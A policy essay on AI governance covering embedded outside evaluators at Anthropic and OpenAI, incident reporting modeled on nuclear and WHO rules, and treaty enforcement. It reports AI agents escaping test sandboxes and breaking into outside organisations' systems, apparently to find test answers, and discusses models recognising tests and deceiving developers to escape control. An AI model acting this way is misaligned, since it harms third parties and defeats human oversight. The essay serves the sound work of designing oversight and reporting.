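*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As a first step, each company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Later in the essay, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wanted companies to set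 voluntary standards together while legislation caught up.

Six employees of the evaluation group METR now have desks and company computers at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They do not have access to customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears the design could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. The six are not allowed to share what they learn with METR colleagues, even those working on other Anthropic projects.

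METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report twice in the autumn, on different terms, so readers can compare what each level of access allows.

| | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| October review | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| November review | A private version of the report, extensive internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
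| Embedded team | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors use them | No veto over findings on risk; narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question |

The October review dealt with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

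Working from one document, the reviewers could test Anthropic's argument and find where it rested on luck, but they could not check the underlying facts themselves or discover an incident the report left out. More access would not stop models from recognising tests, a problem that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations.

With more access, METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's November review, which covered the automation of AI research, again accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low. But *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July. The reviewers had worked with internal data for about 11 weeks, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development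 amid CEO's call to slowdown*. A reader of the public report could not have confidently reached the same conclusion about the threshold.

Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover problems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models broke into outside systems, and had found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff gathering material for METR's review found a fourth case in transcripts that the search had missed. The company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

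OpenAI has been more cautious. Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups. One of these groups, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but judged that they gave evaluators less access than employees have. He seems right, although OpenAI cannot demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable, and the assessors may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

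### Who would judge the companies

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the results. The accord names no common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes. Basu (2026) described it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an arrangement for companies to police themselves.

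Demis Hassabis, who stepped down as head of Google DeepMind in 2026 to work on AI governance, wants government and industry to set safety standards through a joint body. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, objected in Arab News that companies would have too much influence over how such a body was run and financed. She argued that firms that profit from a product should not be the only ones to assess its risks or decide how much risk society accepts. She also asked who would choose Amodei's embedded evaluators; Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own.

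Her objection is strong on the second point. Engineers can say how likely a failure is, but they have no special right to decide how likely is acceptable. On assessment, METR's record so far is better than she might expect. It takes no payment for its work, although companies have given it free use of their models. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The IAEA's team was less blunt about NISA. But the accord would let a company that dislikes such verdicts choose a gentler reviewer next time.

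INPO was also an industry body that judged its own members, so industry control does not necessarily make peer review fail. INPO worked because executives answered to an insurer and a federal regulator as well as their peers. If Anthropic ignored METR's advice today, it would face little besides bad publicity. In banking, which Amodei uses as a comparison, officials sometimes work inside large banks, but they have legal powers that METR lacks. Even legal powers may not be enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve admitted that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

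In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed legislation that would include embedded evaluators. To meet Ramos's objection, such a law should let a public body approve the evaluators and read their unredacted findings. That body would need its own skilled staff, which Ramos wants governments to invest in.

### One accident for all

Nuclear operators have an unusually strong reason to care about one another's safety, because an accident at one company's plant can hurt the others. After Fukushima, Japan's other power companies also had to stop their reactors, and by May 2012 none was running. Under American law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor.

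AI companies have some of this shared interest. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face hack had happened to it, and Altman and Elon Musk supported his call for a slower pace. A much worse incident might bring strict rules for them all. So far, though, the consequences for the companies have been small. No government shut down other companies' models because OpenAI's agents had escaped, and Anthropic, whose own models had broken into outside systems, still sold its shares to the public in November.

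AI companies also compete in a way that American utilities did not in 1979, when most had a local monopoly. A utility lost nothing by teaching another how to maintain its pumps, but an AI developer that shares a better safeguard may give up an advantage in winning customers. Amodei wants companies to compete on safety and also to publish their safety methods so that others can adopt them. These aims conflict whenever the best method is valuable enough to keep secret. Competition can also loosen standards. Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a forum on AI safety diplomacy, writes in *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times) that nine of the twelve leading companies have set thresholds for extra caution but move them for fear of falling behind.

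Governments could give AI developers some of the missing interest in one another's safety by copying the American nuclear liability rule. If one frontier developer's model caused catastrophic damage that exceeded its insurance, the other developers would each owe a share of the excess. They would then have a financial reason to demand proper reviews of one another. The companies would probably resist the idea, and the shares would be hard to set, but the rule would do more to encourage such reviews than an appeal to common responsibility.

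### Antitrust law and trade secrets

Ramos also asked whether American antitrust law would allow the companies to coordinate. That depends on what they agree to do, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support.

Sharing information about dangers raises the fewest antitrust concerns. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to break antitrust law. Companies could probably share methods for testing a safeguard on similar grounds, as long as they didn't discuss prices or launch dates. A joint standard is riskier if it keeps smaller rivals out of the market.

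An agreement to release models more slowly would carry the most legal risk, because it restricts what competitors offer their customers. A safety motive may not protect it. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Congress could pass an exemption for AI safety. The government could also use the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

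Trade secrets are a harder problem, because no exemption makes a company want to reveal them. INPO could put one company's engineers inside another's plant, since many operators had bought similar reactors from the same few manufacturers. Google is unlikely to let OpenAI's engineers study how it trains a model. Independent groups such as METR can do the reviews instead, but companies still worry about what those groups publish. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the company's heavy redactions of METR's November work by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to speed up. The second reason is serious, but a government official with a security clearance could still read the full version.

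### Helping a rival stay safe

Governments have sometimes shared safety technology with countries they regarded as enemies. Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation on nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including cases where it failed, and found that complex technologies take more trust to share. Hatz notes that Ding applies this finding to a proposed AI version of permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

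The basic idea of such a lock is easy to share. In 1962 an American defence official, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt something similar, and neither side had to show the other a warhead. Helping a rival fit a modern lock is harder, because the engineers would need to know how the weapon works, and the owner might suspect them of adding a way to disable it.

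After the Cold War, American and Russian weapons scientists worked together closely to protect nuclear material, visiting each other's laboratories and installing equipment to guard and account for plutonium and uranium. This continued for two decades, until Russia ended most of it in 2014. A smaller programme with Chinese laboratories began in the mid-1990s but stopped within a few years, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapons designs. Both programmes ended when political trust was lost, although the material still needed as much protection as before.

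American and Chinese AI developers could start with safety methods that can be shared in writing, such as a test for whether a model behaves differently when nothing indicates that it is being monitored. Each side could run the test privately on its own models. Helping to monitor a rival's training runs would expose more, because the engineers would see how the rival builds its models. Anthropic does not yet show METR the design of its models, so it is unlikely to show it to engineers from a Chinese developer.

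## Reporting incidents and declaring emergencies

An AI company has good commercial reasons to hide how it trains a model, but weaker ones to hide that the model has broken into someone else's computers. In 2026, four leading American developers had to decide whom to tell about such break-ins, and how soon, with few rules to follow. Nuclear and health officials have had reporting rules for decades, because radiation and viruses also cross borders.

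### Warning the neighbours about a nuclear accident

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union did not tell other countries for more than two days, and by then radiation alarms had gone off at a Swedish nuclear plant. That September, states adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which entered into force a month later.

The duty to notify begins when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and affect safety in another country. The state must then "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected what happened, when and where. Details such as the probable cause, the size of the release and the weather forecast can follow. Each state also names a contact point that is available at all hours, and the IAEA keeps a list of these contacts.

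The convention does not set a radiation level above which a state must report an accident, so the state that had the accident decides whether it matters to other countries. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up traces of radioactive ruthenium, but no government reported an accident. Olivier Masson and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the material had probably come from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia, which Russia denied. The amounts reaching Europe were harmless, so Russia might not have had to report an accident even if the scientists were right.

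Officials use a separate scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), to tell the public how bad an event is. It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Officials consider the harm to people and the environment, the loss of control inside the plant, and how many layers of protection failed, so a near miss that hurt nobody can reach level 3. States rate their own events, and early ratings can be badly wrong, which makes INES useful for explaining an accident but a poor trigger for an emergency response. Japan first rated Fukushima at 4, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 a month after the tsunami.

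### Four questions about an outbreak

Health officials have a more practical test for when to report. Under the International Health Regulations, a government should be able to assess an urgent event within 48 hours of hearing about it. Annex 2 of the regulations gives its officials four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
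4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment. Smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus and new types of human influenza must always be reported. For everything else, officials can notify WHO before they know what the disease is, because none of the questions requires a diagnosis. But when Thomas Haustein and colleagues gave invented outbreaks to national officials in 2009, the officials often disagreed about which ones to report.

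WHO may use news reports, doctors' messages and other unofficial sources without waiting for a government to come forward. It may then ask the government to verify the reports, and the government must begin doing so within 24 hours. On 31 December 2019 WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on a local health authority's website and a post on ProMED, a service that circulates reports of outbreaks. It asked China for information the next day and received a reply on 3 January, later than the rules allow.

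WHO's director-general alone decides whether to declare an international emergency, after consulting a committee of outside experts and the country where the outbreak is happening. The committee on COVID-19 was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the director-general declared an emergency a week later. In July 2022 most of the committee on mpox opposed a declaration, but the director-general made one anyway. The recommendations issued with a declaration lapse after three months unless WHO renews them.

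Since September 2025 there has also been a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to an infectious disease that has spread widely in several countries, overwhelms their health systems and causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing these things. The disease must also require a rapid, coordinated international response across whole governments. Some negotiators also wanted a lower level, so that WHO could raise an alert before an event became an emergency, but states did not adopt one.

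### Why governments keep quiet

The fourth question in Annex 2 also describes the main reason to conceal an outbreak. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021. Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours the next day, and dozens of countries soon imposed restrictions too. The South African government complained that other countries were punishing it for having good laboratories. The bans were also late, since Dutch officials later found the variant in samples taken before South Africa's announcement. A health minister elsewhere could reasonably have concluded that it was better to let another country report first.

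To prevent this, the regulations require governments to justify restrictions that go beyond WHO's advice. But WHO cannot make a government lift a travel ban or compensate the country that reported the outbreak.

Even so, outbreaks have come to light sooner. Emily Chan and colleagues studied WHO's public outbreak reports from 1996 to 2009. The median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from about 30 days to 14, and the time to public disclosure fell from 40 days to 19. The internet and better laboratories probably explain part of the improvement, because the new regulations took effect only in 2007.

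Detecting a health threat still often takes longer than reporting it. In a 2023 study, Aaron Bochner and colleagues examined 41 health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials detected 54% of them within a week of their start, and 71% were reported to the responsible health authority within a day of detection. Those reports went to authorities inside each country, so the study provides little evidence of how readily governments tell WHO.

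### The break-ins of 2026

The best-known AI incident began when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents got out of the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, called the FBI, and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, though it did not yet know whose agent it was.

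OpenAI worked that out several days later. The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cited Reuters' sources as saying that staff found evidence in OpenAI's logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke about the hack around 20 July. OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity, which may be true, but Reuters' sources said that OpenAI recognised its responsibility only after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. There had also been warning signs weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

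Reporting was slower in the Australian case. An OpenAI agent entered a government portal for health statistics on 18 June, and the company discovered this on 11 August. OpenAI did not tell the agency responsible until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox for reporting software flaws, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The agency took another five days to inform Australia's cyber-intelligence service. OpenAI later apologised for not notifying the government promptly, as Smalley and Greig (2026) reported.

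Anthropic started searching its own records two days after OpenAI's announcement. It found three cases within a day, told the affected organisations three days later and published an account on 30 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. A fourth case, found during preparations for METR's review, dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

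Google and Meta learned of their models' break-ins from Irregular, an outside firm that ran the tests. Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July. Meta disclosed its case in August. Google confirmed three break-ins on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. ETV Bharat reported that Google had informed the authorities and the companies concerned, but saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended.

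| Developer and victim | Break-in | First to notice | Developer knew | Victim knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 18–19 July | By 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| OpenAI, Australian portal | 18 June | OpenAI | 11 August | 10 September | 23 September |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Anthropic | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
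| Google, three companies | May | Irregular | Late July | By 18 September | 18 September |

Patients with a new disease usually know they are ill, even if nobody knows the cause, but the victim of an AI break-in may not know that anything has happened. Of the victims in the table, only Hugging Face is known to have noticed on its own. A reporting system that relied on victims to report break-ins would therefore miss many of them.

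Developers also face a problem similar to South Africa's. OpenAI was preparing for a possible sale of shares when the news broke, and Australia threatened it with legal consequences. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned that silence from Google, Meta and other developers did not mean they had nothing to report. Within two months, Google and Meta had both confirmed break-ins.

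But Anthropic's search also shows why public disclosure is worth the embarrassment. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for and find three break-ins that the victims might otherwise never have known about. A confidential report to a government would not have prompted that search unless the government had passed the warning on.

### Annex 2 and the Hugging Face hack

The health questions need only slight changes to work for AI. Suppose an American official had applied them to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face were first in touch.

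1. *Has the incident caused serious harm outside the developer, or could it soon do so?* This was arguable. The agents had used stolen credentials and reached a production database, but nobody had been hurt and the intrusion was over.
2. *Is it unusual or unexpected?* Yes. OpenAI itself called it unprecedented the next day.
3. *Is there a significant risk that it will affect systems in other countries?* Yes. Developers all over the world use Hugging Face, and the agents had also got into accounts on other online services.
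4. *Is there a significant risk that governments will restrict the model or services based on it?* Probably. The US government had restricted two Anthropic models the month before because of a weakness in their safeguards.

Two clear answers would be enough, so the United States would have had to notify an international body without first resolving the dispute over how much harm the agents had done. The decision would have been even easier for the Australian portal, because the victim was a foreign government.

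If WHO's time limits had applied to the developer, OpenAI would have had 48 hours to assess what it had found and another 24 to report it. It found the evidence of the Hugging Face hack on 18 or 19 July, so its announcement on 21 July would have been in time. For the Australian break-in, the deadline would have been 14 August, which OpenAI missed by 27 days. Time limits would have helped Australia, but they would not have made OpenAI notice the Hugging Face hack sooner, which would have required better monitoring during the tests.

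The second question will also become less useful over time. An agent breaking out of a test was unusual in July, but by September four companies had reported something similar. If such events become routine, officials will have to rely on the other questions or keep some events on the list permanently, as WHO does with smallpox. I would start with any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems and any theft of a frontier model's weights.

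### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 obliges large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that the laws of California, New York and Illinois all define such an incident in the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if three further conditions hold:

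- The model used deceptive techniques against the developer.
- It did so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.
- The incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the Hugging Face hack might meet the first two conditions. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, but not to provoke an attack on a real company. The third condition was the hardest to meet, because the damage fell far short of a catastrophe. Their main objection is that a developer may have to investigate an incident thoroughly before it can tell whether the law applies, even though a report is meant to start such an investigation. Annex 2 avoids this problem because its questions cover risks that officials can judge early.

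The state would learn little even from a reportable incident, since the laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to be able to ask how the developer detected the incident, how long that took and whether there had been earlier warnings. A developer could send a brief notice first and a full report afterwards, so that reporting doesn't distract engineers during an emergency. The nuclear convention divides its reports in much the same way.

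OpenAI now supports a wider law. In August it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This requirement would cover the Hugging Face hack. *Trust but Verify* likewise concluded that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

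The European Union's rules are stricter on paper. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU's code of practice gives its signatories two days to make a first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. On that timetable, OpenAI would have had until about 24 July to report the Hugging Face hack. But the AI Act covers models on the European market, and it is uncertain whether it applies to an internal prototype. The Commission also could not fine these developers until August.

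None of these laws clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia anything. A California state agency that receives a report has no duty to warn a foreign government. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict sharing information about companies' internal use of models. The EU can share confidential information with other countries, but only after making agreements with them.

Volunteers and international officials already collect unofficial reports. The AI Incident Database (2026) has an entry on the Hugging Face hack that links to a dozen reports, and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, classified the hack as an AI incident. These services resemble the sources that alerted WHO to Wuhan, but they have no right to ask a government or company for an answer. They also depend on somebody making an incident public, so they could not have warned Australia in August.

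The easiest improvement would be a list of contact points like the IAEA's. Each government would name an office that can be reached at any hour, and each frontier developer would have to know whom to call. Such a list would have left OpenAI no excuse for reporting the Australian break-in to a public mailbox, though it would not have shortened the 54 days the company took to discover the break-in.

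### The line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to set up a narrower arrangement. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that, after their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi announced a channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The two governments also agreed to work on crisis communications between their militaries.

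A US-China channel could be most useful when an AI agent from one country breaks into a sensitive system in the other. The victim would have no quick way of knowing whether the other government had ordered the attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought it unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case. A prompt call would help, but only if the caller knew about the incident. OpenAI took several days to recognise its own agent's work, so the White House could not have explained it to Beijing during that time.

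The same report quoted investor Stephen Wu asking whether the agreement would define an "incident" and who would answer at each end. Both questions were still open just before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the new rule is about military conduct, and neither government appears to have published a definition of an AI incident.

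A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was more specific. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar agreement on AI could cover any known or suspected intrusion by an autonomous agent into the other country's government systems or critical infrastructure. Each country would have to report intrusions by its own agents and could ask about those it had suffered, but neither would need to reveal how its models worked.

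A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing declined. Regular test calls would at least show whether the line worked, and would be less awkward than a first call during a crisis.

### Who could declare an AI emergency

Nobody is currently responsible for declaring an AI emergency. The UN's scientific panel on AI can publish a brief after an incident, but its members are part-time experts with no duty to respond to emergencies. The UN secretary-general can bring a threat to the Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any binding measure. The network of government testing institutes has much of the necessary technical skill, but China does not belong to it. The new institution proposed in the Nordic leaders'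 Call would bring states together when models crossed capability thresholds, which might happen without an incident.

The government that hosts a developer can act fastest. The US order in June led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, although no international body had declared an emergency. An international declaration could not have that effect without American cooperation. But the body issuing it could tell other governments and developers what to look for, much as WHO does in its recommendations during an outbreak.

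After the Hugging Face hack, a useful declaration would have asked every frontier developer to search its test records for similar break-ins, preserve the evidence and suspend that kind of test until it had checked the containment. Anthropic did much of this on its own initiative. A declaration would have given other developers the same instructions on the same day, and governments could have asked which of them had complied. It should expire after a few weeks unless the body that issued it renews it, because suspending safety tests unnecessarily would itself be dangerous.

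The decision should probably rest with one official, advised by a small standing group of testers and security experts from several countries, including China. The mpox case is a good argument for letting that official act when the experts disagree. There should also be a lower alert level, which WHO still lacks, because a technical warning about a flaw in test environments does not need the same publicity as a model spreading beyond its developer's control. Critics accused WHO of overreacting in 2009, when the swine flu pandemic proved milder than many had feared. If an AI body declared an emergency after every break-in, governments would soon start to ignore it.

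Such an official would need a way to learn about incidents that companies had not reported. Embedded evaluators could raise an alarm directly if their contracts allowed it, and victims and researchers should be able to do the same. Like WHO, the official could then ask the host government to verify the report within 24 hours, and warn other countries if the government refused.

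## Getting states to join and to comply

A government that refused to verify an AI incident under such a system would face little more than embarrassment, and one that never joined would not face even that. Negotiators in older regimes have tried sanctions, tariffs and trade bans to get states to join and comply. Researchers have gathered evidence on which treaties change what states do.

### What 224 studies found about treaties

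*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the largest attempt to combine this evidence. The team searched 11 databases for statistical studies of treaties with more than two parties (Steven Hoffman, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Democracy Without Borders). Out of 24,096 records they kept 224 studies, 82 of which gave enough detail for their results to be combined. Because the studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and migration, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty).

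Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that studies linked the Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour. They suspect that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

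The team compared four features of treaty design outside trade and finance, and only enforcement was associated with better results. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Mathieu Poirier defined enforcement as the possibility of a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This is discouraging for AI governance, because most measures governments might accept soon, such as pledge and review, rely on transparency.

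Treaties negotiated by a few countries also seemed to do better than those negotiated by hundreds. Studies found that treaties had larger effects when they were signed than when they were ratified or entered into force. Both findings are mildly encouraging for a small agreement between the states that host frontier developers.

Trade treaties may work because a state harmed by a breach can retaliate. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions and can bring claims against one another. No state has a comparable way to respond when another mistreats its own citizens. An AI agreement between the United States and China would fall between these two cases. Either country could respond to cheating by resuming its own development, as under an arms treaty, but that would bring back the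 danger both had agreed to avoid.

The synthesis has serious limits. A Z-statistic measures confidence that an effect exists, so a very large study can produce a high one for a tiny effect. States also choose whether to accept enforcement, and those that already intend to comply will accept penalties more readily, so researchers may credit the penalties with compliance that would have happened anyway. And the average for a whole field can hide a success. The team found no overall effect for maritime treaties, but Scott Barrett and his co-authors wrote in Project Syndicate that more than 99% of oil now travels in line with the technical standards of MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. Ports can refuse ships that don't meet the standards.

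The evidence gives negotiators reason to be suspicious of an AI treaty with no penalties for breaking it. But it doesn't show that adding penalties would help, especially if the United States or China stayed out because of them.

### The ozone treaty's ban on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol dealt with joining and complying separately. To get states to join, it restricted trade with those that didn't. The original rule, in UNEP's *Article 4*, gave each party one year from the protocol's entry into force to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-members. The parties would then draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those too. They later extended the rule to new groups of chemicals. A state that stayed out could still trade if the parties found that it complied with the protocol's limits, so the restrictions depended more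 on a state's behaviour than on whether it had joined.

The ban stopped factories from moving to countries outside the treaty and selling back to members. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that it also made staying out more costly as others joined, because the market open to outsiders kept shrinking. Barrett argues that once enough countries have joined, joining becomes self-reinforcing.

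The ban's effect is hard to separate from other influences. India, which had planned to expand its production of CFCs, joined in 1992, but only after richer countries had agreed to help with the cost. According to The Wilson Quarterly, a study by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that the protocol had almost no independent effect, because countries were already cutting back voluntarily. The study covered cuts only up to 1989, the year the protocol took effect, so it is weak evidence about the complete phase-out that followed. It does suggest that the first cuts cost early members little. South Korea is better evidence for the ban's effect, because it was a large exporter of electronics and appliances, and fear for those exports was one of its reasons for joining in 1992.

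The parties dealt with broken promises more gently. When Russia could not meet the 1996 deadline for ending production of the chemicals, they gave it more time but limited its exports of them, and donors made their aid conditional on a timetable. Russia closed its production plants at the end of 2000.

### Ten states and a trade ban

A small example, simplified from a model Barrett published in 2016, shows how the ban works. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out the model in algebra.

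Ten identical states are considering a treaty. A state gives up 4 units of benefit to join. Each member's efforts give 1 unit to every state, including non-members. Trade with each partner is worth 1 unit to a state.

Without a trade ban, a state that joins pays 4 and gets back only 1 from its own efforts, so it loses 3 however many others have joined. No state joins, and each has 9, all from trade. Every state would be better off if all ten joined, because each would then have 15 (10 from the treaty plus 9 from trade, minus the cost of 4).

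Now suppose that members and non-members are barred from trading with each other. The table shows what one state ends up with, depending on how many of the other nine have joined. The last column is for a state that would have to pay 12 to join.

| Others that have joined | Stays out | Joins at a cost of 4 | Joins at a cost of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | −3 | −11 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | −5 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
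| 7 | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 15 | 7 |

A state outside the treaty always has a total benefit of 9, because each state that joins gives it 1 in protection but stops trading with it, which takes away 1. An ordinary state breaks even by joining once six others have joined, and gains once seven have. With fewer than six other members, a member does better by leaving, so a treaty that starts too small will collapse. The state with a cost of 12 stays out even if all nine others join.

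A state's decision to join depends as much on the value of trade as on the cost of joining. If trade with each partner were worth 2, the high-cost state would join once eight others had. If trade were worth only half as much as in the table, even an ordinary state would not join until eight others had.

A state gets the protection that other members provide whether or not it joins, so that protection does not affect its choice. A group of countries without frontier developers could therefore put pressure on the United States solely through their ability to refuse trade, even if their own membership did little for AI safety.

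### Which state is America, and which is China?

Whether the United States and China would join depends on what the treaty demands. Reporting incidents and testing for biological risks would be a small burden for either country, but both governments behave as if slowing frontier development would be a heavy one. Bremmer (2026), in *The world isn't governing AI fast enough*, said after the September summit that neither was willing to slow down. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that China would be accepting a limit on frontier development just as its advantages were growing, since its models are catching up and it is adding power stations much faster than the United States.

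Restraint is also less of a burden for a state if its closest rival accepts it. Suppose the burden of joining a treaty is 12 for the United States if China stays out, but only 4 if China joins. With the other eight states in the treaty and China outside, the United States would have a payoff of 5 if it joined and 9 if it didn't. If China joined, those payoffs would be 15 and 9. China faces the same choice about the United States, so each would join if it were sure the other would.

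Boris Babic and Brian Wong, who call the "AI race" a misnomer in Fortune (2026), compare competition over AI to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together and will settle for a hare if they doubt each other. Lee, in *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI*, sees it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country gains by racing ahead even when it knows that its rival has stopped. The difference matters for treaty design because reliable verification may be enough in a stag hunt, while a prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating.

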